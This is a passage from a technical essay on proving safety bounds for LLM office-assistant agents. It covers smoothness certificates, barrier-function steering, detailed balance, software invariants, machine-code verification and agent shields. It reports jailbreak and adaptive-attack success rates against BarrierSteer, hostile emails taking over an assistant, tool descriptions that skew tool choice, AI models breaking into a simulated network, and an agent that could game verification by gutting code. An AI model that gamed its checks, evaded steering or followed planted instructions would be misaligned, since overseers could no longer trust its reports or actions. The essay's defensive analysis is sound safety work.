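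A bound of 10^264 is too large to extend a test result to other texts. If a test finds a safety margin of 0.5, the result covers only inputs within 0.5/10^264 of the tested one, and no two different texts are that close. The true worst-case sensitivity is probably far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with this bound was 160, against 148,480 in the comparison model, which is far from the worst case the bound allows for. But a proof can't rely on this measurement, because it covers only the texts in the batch. Computing the worst-case sensitivity exactly is computationally intractable in general, even for simpler networks.

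Measurements on real text have the same weakness. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) calculated how sensitive the attention layers of two older models, BERT and GPT-2, were at particular inputs. Each figure describes the effect of extremely small changes around one input, but even the smallest possible edit to a text is a larger change than that.

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Newhouse and colleagues trained a much smaller transformer on Shakespeare with a bound below 2, and it performed well for its size. In 2026, *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* introduced a class of transformers that have a bound by construction, and proved that they can approximate any function in a certain space of limited-sensitivity functions. However, the right function for an office assistant probably doesn't belong to such a space, because "Pay this invoice" and "Don't pay this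 invoice" differ by one word but call for opposite actions.

### From smooth scores to tool calls

Even a smooth model has to make discrete choices. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, and an agent's decision to use a tool may depend on the single token that opens a tool call. Suppose the agent always picks the option with the higher score, and "send the payment" scores 2.01 while "ask the manager" scores 2.00. A change of 0.02 in either score can reverse the decision. If the agent picks at random according to the scores, the probability of paying changes smoothly, but each choice still either sends the payment or doesn't.

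A Lipschitz bound can guarantee that a small change in the input won't change the choice, provided one option is far enough ahead. If every score changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, and the leading score is ahead by m, the choice stays the same for all inputs within a distance of m/(2L) from the original. This certificate works for images, where a small change in brightness is a small change in the input. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended it to image classifiers with billions of parameters, using an architecture that avoids attention because attention's sensitivity is hard to control.

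Words are further apart. Newhouse and colleagues limit each token's initial vector to a typical entry size of 1, and two unrelated vectors of that size are about 1.4 apart. To cover replacing one word with an unrelated one, a model with a bound of 10 would need a lead of 2 × 10 × 1.4 = 28, or odds of more than a trillion to one in favour of its choice. Inserting a word is even harder to cover, because every later word moves along by one position and the two texts then differ almost everywhere.

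Experiments confirm that small edits change tool use. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B pairs of programming requests that differed only in the verb. Asking it to "write" a function often produced a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the function could produce a text answer instead. That is reasonable, since the two requests are for different things. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found a less defensible case. When two tools were identical, adding a sentence to one tool's description calling it the most effective made two models use it more than seven times as often as the other.

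An assistant should ignore some small edits to its input and react strongly to others. It should treat "Friday morning" and "Friday AM" alike (example adapted from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026), but it should notice an added "not". A useful smoothness bound would therefore have to measure distance in meaning, and somebody would have to validate that measure before a proof could rely on it.

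An assessor who receives a smoothness certificate should ask which rewordings of a tested request fall within its radius. The certificate passes if these include the variations that the agent will meet in use. It is false if two requests within the radius lead to different actions. If the radius contains only the tested request, the certificate may be correct, but it adds nothing to the test.

### Barrier functions for text

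A barrier function needs a safe set, a model of how the state changes and a counterpart to braking, but it doesn't need global smoothness. Three groups have tried to supply these requirements for language models. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) and *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adjust a model's internal vectors while it produces text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) replaces an agent's risky actions with safer ones.

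| Method | State | Safe set | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | The vectors of all tokens as they pass through the layers | States in which the last token's toxicity score is below a threshold | The score keeps a fixed distance from the threshold in a simplified transformer |
| Tran and colleagues | The model's internal vector at one layer, after each new token | Vectors that trained classifiers score as safe | Each correction satisfies the barrier condition in a one-step approximation |
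| Pandya and colleagues | An encoding of the agent's recent observations and actions | States from which some policy can avoid failure indefinitely | An ideal value function identifies this set; no proof covers the trained version |

Singh and colleagues prove the strongest theorem. They treat a vector's passage through the layers as continuous motion, with network depth as time. Let h be the threshold minus the toxicity score, so that h is positive when the text is acceptable. Their controller adjusts the first token's vector, which affects the last token's through attention. It aims to restore h to a target value, and they prove that h never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is smaller.

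The theorem requires that the toxicity score be smooth, that the push always have some effect on it, and that the text start with enough clearance and not be losing it too fast. It also assumes that the push is continuous and can be as strong as necessary. For a car, the latter would mean brakes of unlimited power. The simplified transformer leaves out separate layers, rounding errors, the rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones, and the random choice of words. Singh and colleagues explicitly make no claims about deployed language models.

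Singh and colleagues tested the controller on a model with two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 runs, h never fell below zero, but in two runs (1.3%) it fell below the minimum clearance that the theorem guarantees. A plausible cause, which they have not confirmed, is that the simulation applied control in steps, while the theorem assumes continuous control. The controller used 56 times as much effort as an ordinary barrier filter. When an adversary disturbed the push by up to 0.10, h fell below zero in 18% of runs, compared with 55% for the ordinary filter.

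Tran and colleagues developed BarrierSteer, a method that works with real language models. They collected responses labelled safe or unsafe and recorded the model's internal vector at every token. Every vector from an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including those from harmless opening words. They trained classifiers whose output b is positive for safe vectors and negative for unsafe ones. While the model writes, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change to the vector's movement that satisfies the barrier condition.

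Their theorem shows that each correction satisfies the condition, provided that b is smooth and a simple local model describes how the vector moves from one token to the next. If the vector is already outside the safe set, the condition only requires it to move back gradually. At the setting Tran and colleagues used for their main results, the guaranteed rate is about 1% of the remaining violation per token. Halving the violation could then take 69 tokens, enough for several sentences of harmful text. The vector may return much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

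The test results are better than the theorem alone would suggest. Tran and colleagues ran nine known types of attack against four models, using harmful requests that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 6% to 51% of the time without protection, depending on the model, and at most 1.3% of the time with BarrierSteer. But an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, succeeded in 53% of attempts on Gemma-2-9B, 25% on Qwen2-1.5B, 20% on Ministral-8B and 2% on Llama2-7B.

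Stronger steering on Qwen2-1.5B cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 13%, but it also made the model refuse 60% of harmless requests instead of 29%. Even at the main setting, the model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 25% to 13%.

Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in the world. In their shopping test, an agent must get a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and can remove at most five items. The safety margin is the budget minus the cart's total. A cart of ten $9 items is $40 over budget but recoverable, because removing five leaves $45. If the items are $12 each, removing five leaves $60, and no policy can prevent failure. The value function generalises this reasoning by giving, for each state, the smallest margin that the best possible policy would ever reach. A negative value means failure is unavoidable.

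Software that knows the prices can do this calculation exactly for a shopping cart. For harder cases, Pandya and colleagues use trial and error in a simulator to train a small language model, ReGuard, to approximate the value function. When ReGuard predicts failure, it substitutes its own action. It kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting positions, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o without special training. In a simple driving simulation, ReGuard failed in 18.8% of runs, compared with 13.2% for a version given the vehicle's true position and 59.4% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

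ReGuard erred in the dangerous direction, flagging only 56% of the driving actions from which its own fallback could not recover. A proof about the ideal value function does not protect against such errors, because the agent runs the trained approximation. An assessor should ask for the rate of missed warnings on episodes that ended in failure. A single crash from a state with a positive predicted value shows that the approximation is wrong for that state.

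### Whether a learned safe set tracks harm

For the methods that use a classifier, a perfect barrier would ensure that every output has an acceptable score. Harm could still come from outputs that the classifier wrongly scores as safe. The proof puts no limit on the number of these outputs, so the assessor has to estimate it from tests of the classifier.

Steering can make those tests misleading. Suppose a model drafts 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier catches 95. Blocking the 95 would leave 5 harmful answers. Steering instead alters the 95 until they score as safe. If one in ten of those is still harmful, the total is 14 or 15, about three times the number expected from the classifier's measured miss rate. The classifier should be tested on steered outputs, preferably against someone who is trying to fool it. The 53% success rate on Gemma-2-9B came from that kind of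 test.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the classifiers capturing the intended property, and that it applies to internal vectors, not to the text. They used another classifier to judge the harmfulness of the final text, so any errors it made would affect the reported rates.

Singh and colleagues give an example of a proper link between a score and its target. They allow a smooth substitute for toxicity classifiers that are not smooth. If the two never differ by more than η, and the controller keeps a margin of ε on the substitute, the original classifier keeps a margin of at least ε − η. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, that margin is at least 0.06. The same reasoning would link the classifier to harm if somebody could measure harm on the same scale and prove a limit on how far the two can differ. Nobody has done this for toxicity, let alone for misleading emails.

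The harm an office assistant does often depends on the effects of its commands rather than their wording. A command to delete a folder contains nothing toxic, and whether it does damage depends on what is in the folder. Pandya and colleagues' approach suits this case better because they can define their margin directly in terms of money or files. The difficulty then moves to the dynamics, because they need a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and they acknowledge that building one remains an open problem for many kinds of agent. A guarantee relative to learned dynamics applies to actual harm only as far as the simulator has been checked against real outcomes.

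### Detailed balance in agents

A different possibility is that language models follow a statistical law of their own. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, report evidence for one borrowed from the physics of systems in equilibrium. In such a system, every process happens as often as its reverse. For an agent that moves between states f and g, the condition is

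π(f) × P(g|f) = π(g) × P(f|g),

where π(f) is the long-run share of time the agent spends in f, and P(g|f) is the probability that its next state is g when the present one is f. If this holds for every pair, each state has a potential V, comparable to height on a landscape, such that

log [P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = βV(f) − βV(g).

The constant β sets the scale. Moves to a lower potential are more likely than their reverses. If moving from A to B is 8 times as likely as moving back, and moving from B to C is twice as likely as moving back, then moving from A to C must be 16 times as likely as moving from C to A. Around any closed loop, the logarithms of these ratios must sum to zero. An arbitrary set of transition probabilities would not usually have this property, so a test could show that the condition doesn't hold.

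Song and colleagues gave models a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. A model given WIZARDS might answer BUZZY, for example. They ran 20,000 generations on each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 13, and both kept returning to ATTITUDE. GPT-5 Nano produced 645, enough for a proper test. The data contained 140 triplets of words with measured transitions between every pair. For each triplet, the logarithms of the transition probabilities added up to the same total in both directions around the loop, within measurement error.

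The fitting task was closer to real work. An agent that used several language models and prompts proposed formulas to fit a dataset, and each formula was a state. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas and estimated a potential for each formula. The differences in potential correlated with the measured log ratios at r = 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

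Since they fitted the potentials to the same transitions, some correlation was to be expected. When they redirected the transitions at random and repeated the fit, the correlation was about 0. Simulated data that obeyed detailed balance exactly gave 0.97. The word task with GPT-5 Nano gave 0.77, between 0.15 for random data and 0.90 for exact balance. Three further tasks with Qwen2.5-72B gave 0.58, 0.79 and 0.84, though the last two values came from only 15 and 7 pairs of states. Two agents whose states were meaningless strings of digits gave 0.37 and 0.43 and failed the test. The law therefore seems to be a real but approximate tendency in these tasks.

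A state with low potential is not necessarily safe or even good. Song and colleagues point out that the formulas their agent favoured did not necessarily fit the data better. They also found an explicit formula for the potential, with 49 parameters. Among the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%, about 70% lowered this potential and 26% raised it. Detailed balance permits such increases as long as the reverse transitions are more likely, and some may reflect errors in the formula. But an engineer could not use this potential as a safety barrier that depends on the agent never raising it.

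### Using common transitions to bound rare ones

If detailed balance held exactly, it could do something that ordinary testing can't. The equation for the potential can be rearranged as

P(g|f) = P(f|g) × e^(βV(f) − βV(g)).

The probability of the reverse move, P(f|g), is at most 1, so the probability of moving from f to g is at most e^−(βV(g) − βV(f)). A rise of 20.7 in βV would limit it to one in a billion. An engineer could establish this limit without observing the rare transition, because differences in potential add up along a path. Three successive steps, each a thousand times less likely than its reverse, give a total rise of 20.7, and each could be measured with some tens of thousands of samples. Such a law would fully qualify as a structural prior.

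The measured law is too imprecise for this use. An error of 2.3 in βV changes the bound by a factor of ten, and errors can accumulate along the path. A correlation describes typical agreement, but a bound depends on the largest deviation. Song and colleagues found systematic deviations at high potentials in the word task, where the rare states are. They also excluded pairs whose potentials differed by more than about 10, because 20,000 samples are too few to measure a larger difference.

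Irreversible actions cause a more basic problem. If the assistant erases an archive that has no backup, the probability of returning to the earlier state is zero. The ratio in the equation then contains a zero, so no finite potential can satisfy the equation. Sent emails and completed payments are similar. Most of the pairs in Song and colleagues' data had transitions in only one direction, so they could test only an inequality for those pairs. They add that the law may not apply when states involve many tool calls and much interaction with an outside environment, as the office assistant's do.

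Common transitions reveal little about rare actions. Suppose an agent obeys detailed balance perfectly, except that at each step it has a one-in-a-million chance of erasing the archive. In 50,228 transitions, the expected number of erasures is 0.05, so there is about a 95% chance that the records would contain none. Every loop in those records would still balance, and the correlation would be unchanged. Yet at 200 actions a day, the agent would have about a 5% chance of erasing the archive within a working year of 250 days. Ruling out such an agent would require a reason to believe that the law also covers erasure, and the transition data don't provide one.

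Song and colleagues describe one way to make rare actions rarer without a law of this kind. The agent draws several candidate actions from the model and acts only if enough of them agree. If the model proposes a harmful action 1% of the time, and the agent requires at least six identical proposals out of ten independent samples, the chance that the harmful action goes ahead is about two in ten billion. But the 1% rate applies only to a particular prompt. If a hostile email raises it to 90%, the harmful action goes ahead 99.8% of the time under the same rule. An assessor should therefore measure the rate on prompts written to provoke the action, because voting filters out occasional errors but makes consistent ones more likely to go ahead.

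## Checking the software environment for rules that always hold

An office assistant acts through other software, such as a file system, a mail server and a payment service. If that software always follows some rules, a proof can rely on them even when the language model is unpredictable.

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas gave a reason to doubt that software has many rules that can be relied on. He had resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned defence against nuclear missiles, and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that engineers in older fields mostly work with continuous functions, which have no sudden jumps. In an example from Wordyard (2007), which recounts the argument, someone who knows how loud a radio is at two settings of the volume knob can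 predict the loudness in between. Software has a vast number of separate states, and knowing how it behaves in one may not help predict how it behaves in the next.

Suppose a payment program stores each amount as a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The program correctly rejects a transfer of £32,767 because it exceeds the daily cap of £5,000. But £32,768 doesn't fit, and on most machines it wraps round to −£32,768. That is below the cap, so the program approves the transfer. Testing the program with £32,767 would not reveal this error.

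Parnas was right that software lacks the continuity of physical systems, which is also why a Lipschitz bound can't extend test results to a program like this one. This argument doesn't settle whether proofs can use some other kind of structure.

### Exact rules instead of continuity

A processor's specification defines what each instruction does to every bit it touches, so engineers don't have to measure the result of a 16-bit addition as they would a tyre's grip. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) points out that a program's machine code fully determines its behaviour once there are formal models of the processor and the operating system. The jump at £32,768 follows from the definition of 16-bit numbers, so a prover that works from the definition will find it without testing individual amounts.

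That still leaves far too many states to examine one at a time. The prover instead uses an invariant, a property that every permitted step preserves. The prover shows that the property holds at the start, and then that no kind of step can break it. By induction, the property holds after any number of steps, even if neighbouring states behave differently. The number of cases to check depends on how many kinds of step there are, which may be a few dozen even when the system has too many states to count.

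### Authority, labels and assets

Some software invariants resemble conservation laws. One concerns authority, the power to use a resource. In an object-capability system, a program can use a resource only if it holds a capability, a reference to the resource that also carries permission to use it. Programs can pass on the capabilities they hold but can't forge new ones.

A short proof shows what this achieves. Draw an arrow from X to Y whenever X holds a capability for Y. Divide everything on the computer into two groups, with the office assistant and its working folder in one and the payroll system in the other. The claim is that if no arrow joins the two groups at the start, none ever will. Only three kinds of step change the arrows:

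- **Create.** X makes a new object Y. Count Y as a member of X's group. The only new arrows run between X and Y, so they stay inside the group.
- **Pass.** X gives Y a capability for Z. To do this, X must already hold capabilities for both Y and Z. Since no existing arrow crosses between the groups, X, Y and Z all belong to the same one, and so does the new arrow from Y to Z.
- **Drop.** X gives up a capability, which only removes an arrow.

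So if no arrow crosses before a step, none crosses after it, or after a billion more steps. Like the PocketFlow proof, this one doesn't depend on how a program chooses its steps, so it holds even if a hostile email has taken over the assistant.

The strongest real example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Sewell and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code limits both what a program can modify and how authority can spread. seL4 also lets two groups of programs exchange messages without exchanging authority, because a program can send a capability through a channel only if it holds a "grant" right for that channel.

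The proof protects payroll only if the list of steps is complete. If an administrator's tool can open any file on request, the system has a fourth kind of step that the proof doesn't cover. The claim also doesn't apply if the assistant and payroll both hold capabilities for a shared service, such as the same mail server, because the arrows already join them.

Passwords are the most common way around these rules. A password gives authority to anyone who reads it, so any channel that carries text can also carry authority. An assessor can search everything the assistant can read for passwords, access keys and login links, and try them. The diagram of arrows is wrong if any of them opens payroll.

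Denning proposed another invariant, this one about information, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every piece of data has a label, such as "public" or "private", and anything computed from several pieces gets a label at least as strict as the strictest of them. Labels can therefore become stricter but never looser, so the rule is more like the law that entropy never falls than the conservation of energy. The rule would catch even the email that says "about twice what you earn", because a label depends on the source of the information, not its wording.

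This protection severely limits what the assistant can do. Once it has read a private file, nobody can tell which of its later words the file influenced, so everything it writes is treated as private and it can no longer email a customer. Companies avoid this by letting a person or a trusted program loosen a label, but the guarantee then depends on every such decision. The choice of whether or when to send something can also reveal information. If the assistant emails a stranger at nine o'clock when a salary is above £50,000 and at ten when it is below, the timing reveals which is true even if the text is harmless. An assessor should ask for a list of everything that can loosen a label, and check that the rules cover the decision to send as well as the content.

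*PerMIT* (2026) applies an invariant to an agent's long-term memory. Its integrity guarantee for a single-user agent's actions holds when the agent starts with no endorsed entries or in any state that satisfies the invariant. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An appendix is more useful to an assessor than the word "verified" because it refers to ten differences between the checked model and the design, and states that the probability bounds and the protocol for sharing trust between users have no machine-checked proof.

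Assets can also have an invariant. An ordinary program that holds the number 100 can copy it and pay it to two people. With a linear type, the compiler rejects code that uses a value twice or fails to use it at all. Move, a language for programs that hold digital assets, treats coins this way, and only the module that defines a coin can create or destroy it. The total therefore changes only through that module. But the compiler doesn't check the module's arithmetic, so someone has to prove separately that splitting a coin conserves value. If the module's "split" function turns a coin worth 100 into coins worth 30 and 80, every later step will preserve the extra 10.

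Unlike conservation of energy, these invariants are rules enforced by design, so an operation that bypasses the enforcement can break them. For example, restoring yesterday's backup of a payment database puts back money that left the account today, even though no line of code duplicates money.

### Machine-code proofs in 2026

Until recently, such proofs were rare because they took so much work. Lim and colleagues report that seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. AI has now made proofs about ordinary software much less laborious.

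*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, began with fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. For each harness, Lim and colleagues write, software combines the compiled harness and library with formal models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and generates a theorem stating that the program never crashes. A Claude agent then writes a proof in the proof language Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and an independent checker verifies it.

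The theorem shows that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no invalid memory access and no failed internal check, whatever the modelled operating system does. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. Some harnesses also compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original, and for those the proof shows that the two always match. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

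When the agent finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. An agent could cheat by rewriting the program so that it does nothing and therefore can't crash. The project penalises changes to the code, and logs and audits all of them. Even when the agent repairs the library honestly, the proof doesn't apply to users' copies that lack the repair.

The theorem also covers only the calls the harness makes, on a single-threaded program for a RISC-V processor. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different standard C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a first step towards closing that gap. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 started in mid-September and by the end of October had a proof covering complete runs of a program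 on x86, the type of processor in most PCs. Their theorem allows the program to crash during start-up, but every run that reaches the program's main function must end in a specified way.

A November 2026 result from Google DeepMind concerns more ambitious properties. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that agents in the AlphaProof Code system wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal, down to individual machine instructions. EconoTimes, in *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), puts the total at about 6.5 million lines and reports that the work took four weeks.

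The proofs cover the confidentiality and authenticity of messages. They also cover forward secrecy (somebody who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (later messages become secret again after an attacker loses access). These results apply to attackers with conventional computers and assume that the underlying cryptographic methods are sound. A separate proof, which treats those methods as idealised operations, shows that the initial key exchange stays secret from a future quantum computer.

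The agents proved all this for a small command-line program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one conversations, not for the whole library. EconoTimes reports that the proof excludes key generation and depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions. Excluding key generation matters because an attacker who can predict a key doesn't need to break the encryption. In 2006 a faulty change to the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL, a cryptography library, left only 32,768 possible keys of each type and size, and the error went unnoticed for almost two years.

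The researchers also put two old bugs back into the program and obtained proofs that each one violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the theorems are not trivially true, but two bugs are a small sample, and both were of a known kind.

### ARIA's move towards software

A year earlier, the Safeguarded AI programme, funded by the British research agency ARIA, had turned towards software after concentrating on controllers for physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, who was also lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, announced that its mathematical tools would now cover a wider range, including software, hardware and systems of several agents.

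Dalrymple's main reason was that general AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI that could use the tools, but cancelled the selection because it expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple also expected AI to change society sooner, which favoured work that could produce results quickly, and information technology gives faster feedback. As AI systems take on longer research tasks by themselves, people will also need better ways to oversee them. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

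These reasons concern speed and demand. Dalrymple doesn't argue that software has more reliable regularities than machines, so the change of direction is little evidence for or against that claim. But because of the change, the programme will test whether proofs about software hold in practice.

### How verified systems have failed

A proof can fail to protect its users in three ways. The checking software may have accepted an invalid proof. The specification may be wrong, so the theorem is true but doesn't rule out the harm. Or one of the assumptions may be false, so the theorem doesn't apply to the real system.

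The broadest study is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues. They examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the protocols to the network, the disk and the operating system, where the proofs relied on assumptions that turned out to be false. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools.

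An earlier study of compilers, which translate source code into machine code, found a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs, compared the results from different compilers, and found more than 325 bugs. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof for most of its stages, did far better than the rest. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which its verified stages mistranslated a program. They found errors in its front end, the first stage, which the proof didn't cover. They also found that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that no PowerPC chip can represent. The next tool in the chain rejected it.

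A case from 2026 has both kinds of fault. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it with over 105 million automated tests. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24. If a file claims to need 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more into them. Every proof about a running Lean program had assumed that the runtime was correct.

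The tests also crashed lean-zip with a 156-byte archive whose header listed the size of its contents as several exabytes. No theorem covered the code that reads archive headers, so this was a gap in the specification.

Even a valid proof can miss a bug if its specification has gaps. Lim and colleagues constructed a small library that reads data in pieces. Given 64 bytes, a program may ask for 40 and then for another 40. The second request should return the 24 that remain, but the library reads 40, going 16 bytes past the end. A typical fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, so a proof that the harness never crashes is valid but misses this bug. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that allow every legal sequence of calls, and have released them for 29 libraries. Proving that these harnesses never crash is harder, because the library's state carries over from one call to the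 next.

AI-written specifications add a subtler risk. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an AI tool that had to formalise the false statement "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct result is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable. Models of existing software can go wrong in a similar way. When Claude was asked to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent, it produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

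Compilers remain a weak point when the proof is about source code. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this problem in zkVMs, systems that produce cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. If the compiler has already changed the program's meaning, the evidence is sound but applies to the wrong program. In the study, an AI agent had up to four hours for each known bug in LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, to find a Rust program that the bug would mistranslate. Proofs about compiled code, such as those for Signal, avoid this danger because they start from the compiler's output.

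Companies can also promise more verification than they complete. In October 2025 two companies said they would verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM. After a bug was discovered, Gunton (2026) wrote in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

| Where the fault lay | Cases | How to look for it | Sign of failure |
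|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Two verification-tool bugs in the 2017 study | Run a second, independently written checker, and give both a false theorem | The checkers disagree, or the false theorem passes |
| Specification | CompCert's front end, lean-zip's archive reader, the harness that reads once, the impossible exponent | Put a known bug into the program and repeat the proof | The proof still succeeds |
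| Assumptions | Connecting code in the 2017 study, CompCert's processor model, Lean's runtime, mistranslated programs | Attack the unverified parts with random data, and run the model and the real program on the same inputs | A crash, or a difference in the results |

A second checker is worth the trouble because, as Lean (2026) notes, disagreement between independent checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The counts above aren't failure rates, since researchers searched where they expected to find bugs. Still, the verified code held up remarkably well in each search, and most faults were in places that a careful reader of the theorem could have listed beforehand.

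### Isolation that nobody has proved

Leip's x86 proof assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with it. On an ordinary Linux computer, a second program with administrator rights can rewrite the first one's memory while it runs. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to a run in which that happens.

Assumed isolation can look like an invariant, because both can be stated as "no outside program ever changes this memory". But an invariant comes with an argument that each permitted step preserves it, as in the proof about arrows between groups. When isolation is only assumed, nobody has examined the steps that other programs and the operating system can take, and any of them might break it. Turning the assumption into an invariant requires a proof about whatever enforces the separation, like the one Sewell and colleagues provided for seL4.

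Companies often rely on assumed isolation at a larger scale. A network diagram may show a firewall keeping the assistant out of payroll, but the firewall is software and may have flaws. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two AI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network. The network had no active defenders, but nobody had deliberately planted a way in. An assessor should therefore assign a probability that assumed isolation will fail, and raise it if the agent, or someone who can influence the agent, has a reason to look for a way through.

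### Secrets that depend on hard problems

Cryptography supplies many of the barriers that software relies on. For example, capabilities sent over a network are usually long random numbers, so the rule that nobody can forge one means only that nobody can guess it. A computer that tried a trillion numbers a second would take about 10^19 years to go through every 128-bit number.

Most cryptography also relies on a hardness assumption, which is that some mathematical problem can't be solved efficiently. Nobody has proved this for the cryptography in common use, and the evidence for it is that capable people have looked for an efficient method and failed. If somebody found an attack on a 128-bit key that took only 2^60 steps, a computer running a trillion steps per second would finish it in 13 days.

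Well-studied encryption methods have been broken. SIKE was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant encryption, and its mathematical basis had been public for about eleven years. In 2022 Castryck and Decru published an attack that recovered a key in roughly an hour on a single processor core. Proofs that assumed SIKE was secure were still logically valid, but their conclusions could no longer be relied on.

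A new discovery can break a hardness assumption, but it can't change the mechanics that determine a car's stopping distance. A hardness assumption should therefore have a review date and a named replacement. Secrecy needs particular care, since an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them after the assumption fails. A later failure usually matters much less for a payment that has already gone through correctly.

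### Programs whose code nobody can see

Even a correct proof about the assistant's own software doesn't cover the systems that receive its messages. In 2015, people discovered that a text message containing a certain string of characters made iPhones restart. A messaging program with a complete proof of correctness could have sent that string, and the proof would still have held.

The objection applies to any program that can send a message to a system whose code is unknown. If the program can send a message m, the recipient might be a system that erases its records whenever it receives m, and nothing in the sender's code can rule this out. A proof about the sender alone therefore cannot show that it is harmless to every possible recipient, unless it sends nothing. The same reasoning applied to the unfamiliar "consolidate" command, where only evidence about the command itself could help.

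Limits on individual programs don't guarantee a limit on their combined effect. Even if every copy of an assistant keeps to a specification of at most one request a second to a supplier's website, 10,000 copies can together send 10,000 a second and take the site offline.

One reply is that senders should only have to follow a service's published rules, and that the recipient is to blame if it fails on a valid message. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety treats drivers much the same way. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the records are lost whoever is at fault.

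A better reply is to prove things about the recipient. If a mail server has a proof that no input below 64 MB can crash it, the sender's behaviour doesn't matter for that kind of harm. The Anthropic and Theorem results make this much more realistic for open-source software than it was a year ago. But the harnesses that Lim and colleagues propose cover only callers that follow the library's rules, and an agent that writes its own code may not follow them. A proof that a server won't crash also doesn't show that it will respond sensibly to a valid but mistaken order for 10,000 chairs.

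An assessor can check what supports the claim that each system the office assistant can contact will respond safely. The payment service may have a published interface, a test account and a limit that its operator enforces. A supplier's automated ordering system may have none of these, and its owner is unlikely to share the code. The company can restrict what the assistant sends to that supplier, or have a person approve each order, but it has no basis for a proof about what happens after the message arrives.

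## Restricting an agent's tools and bounding its risk from logs

A company that can't inspect a supplier's software can still control which tool calls its own agent executes. It can place a shield, a component that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect, between the agent and its tools. The company can then rely on a rule it has imposed where it hasn't found an existing one, much as with software invariants. But a shield can enforce only certain kinds of rules, and an action it permits can still turn out badly.

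### Which rules a shield can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves exactly which rules a shield can enforce. In Ray's setting, the shield sees each action the agent proposes, along with the actions already carried out, and decides at once whether to allow it. It can't take back an action it has allowed. To enforce a rule, the shield must prevent every violation, whatever the agent proposes, and must never block or alter a compliant agent's actions. Without the second requirement, a shield that blocked everything would enforce every rule.

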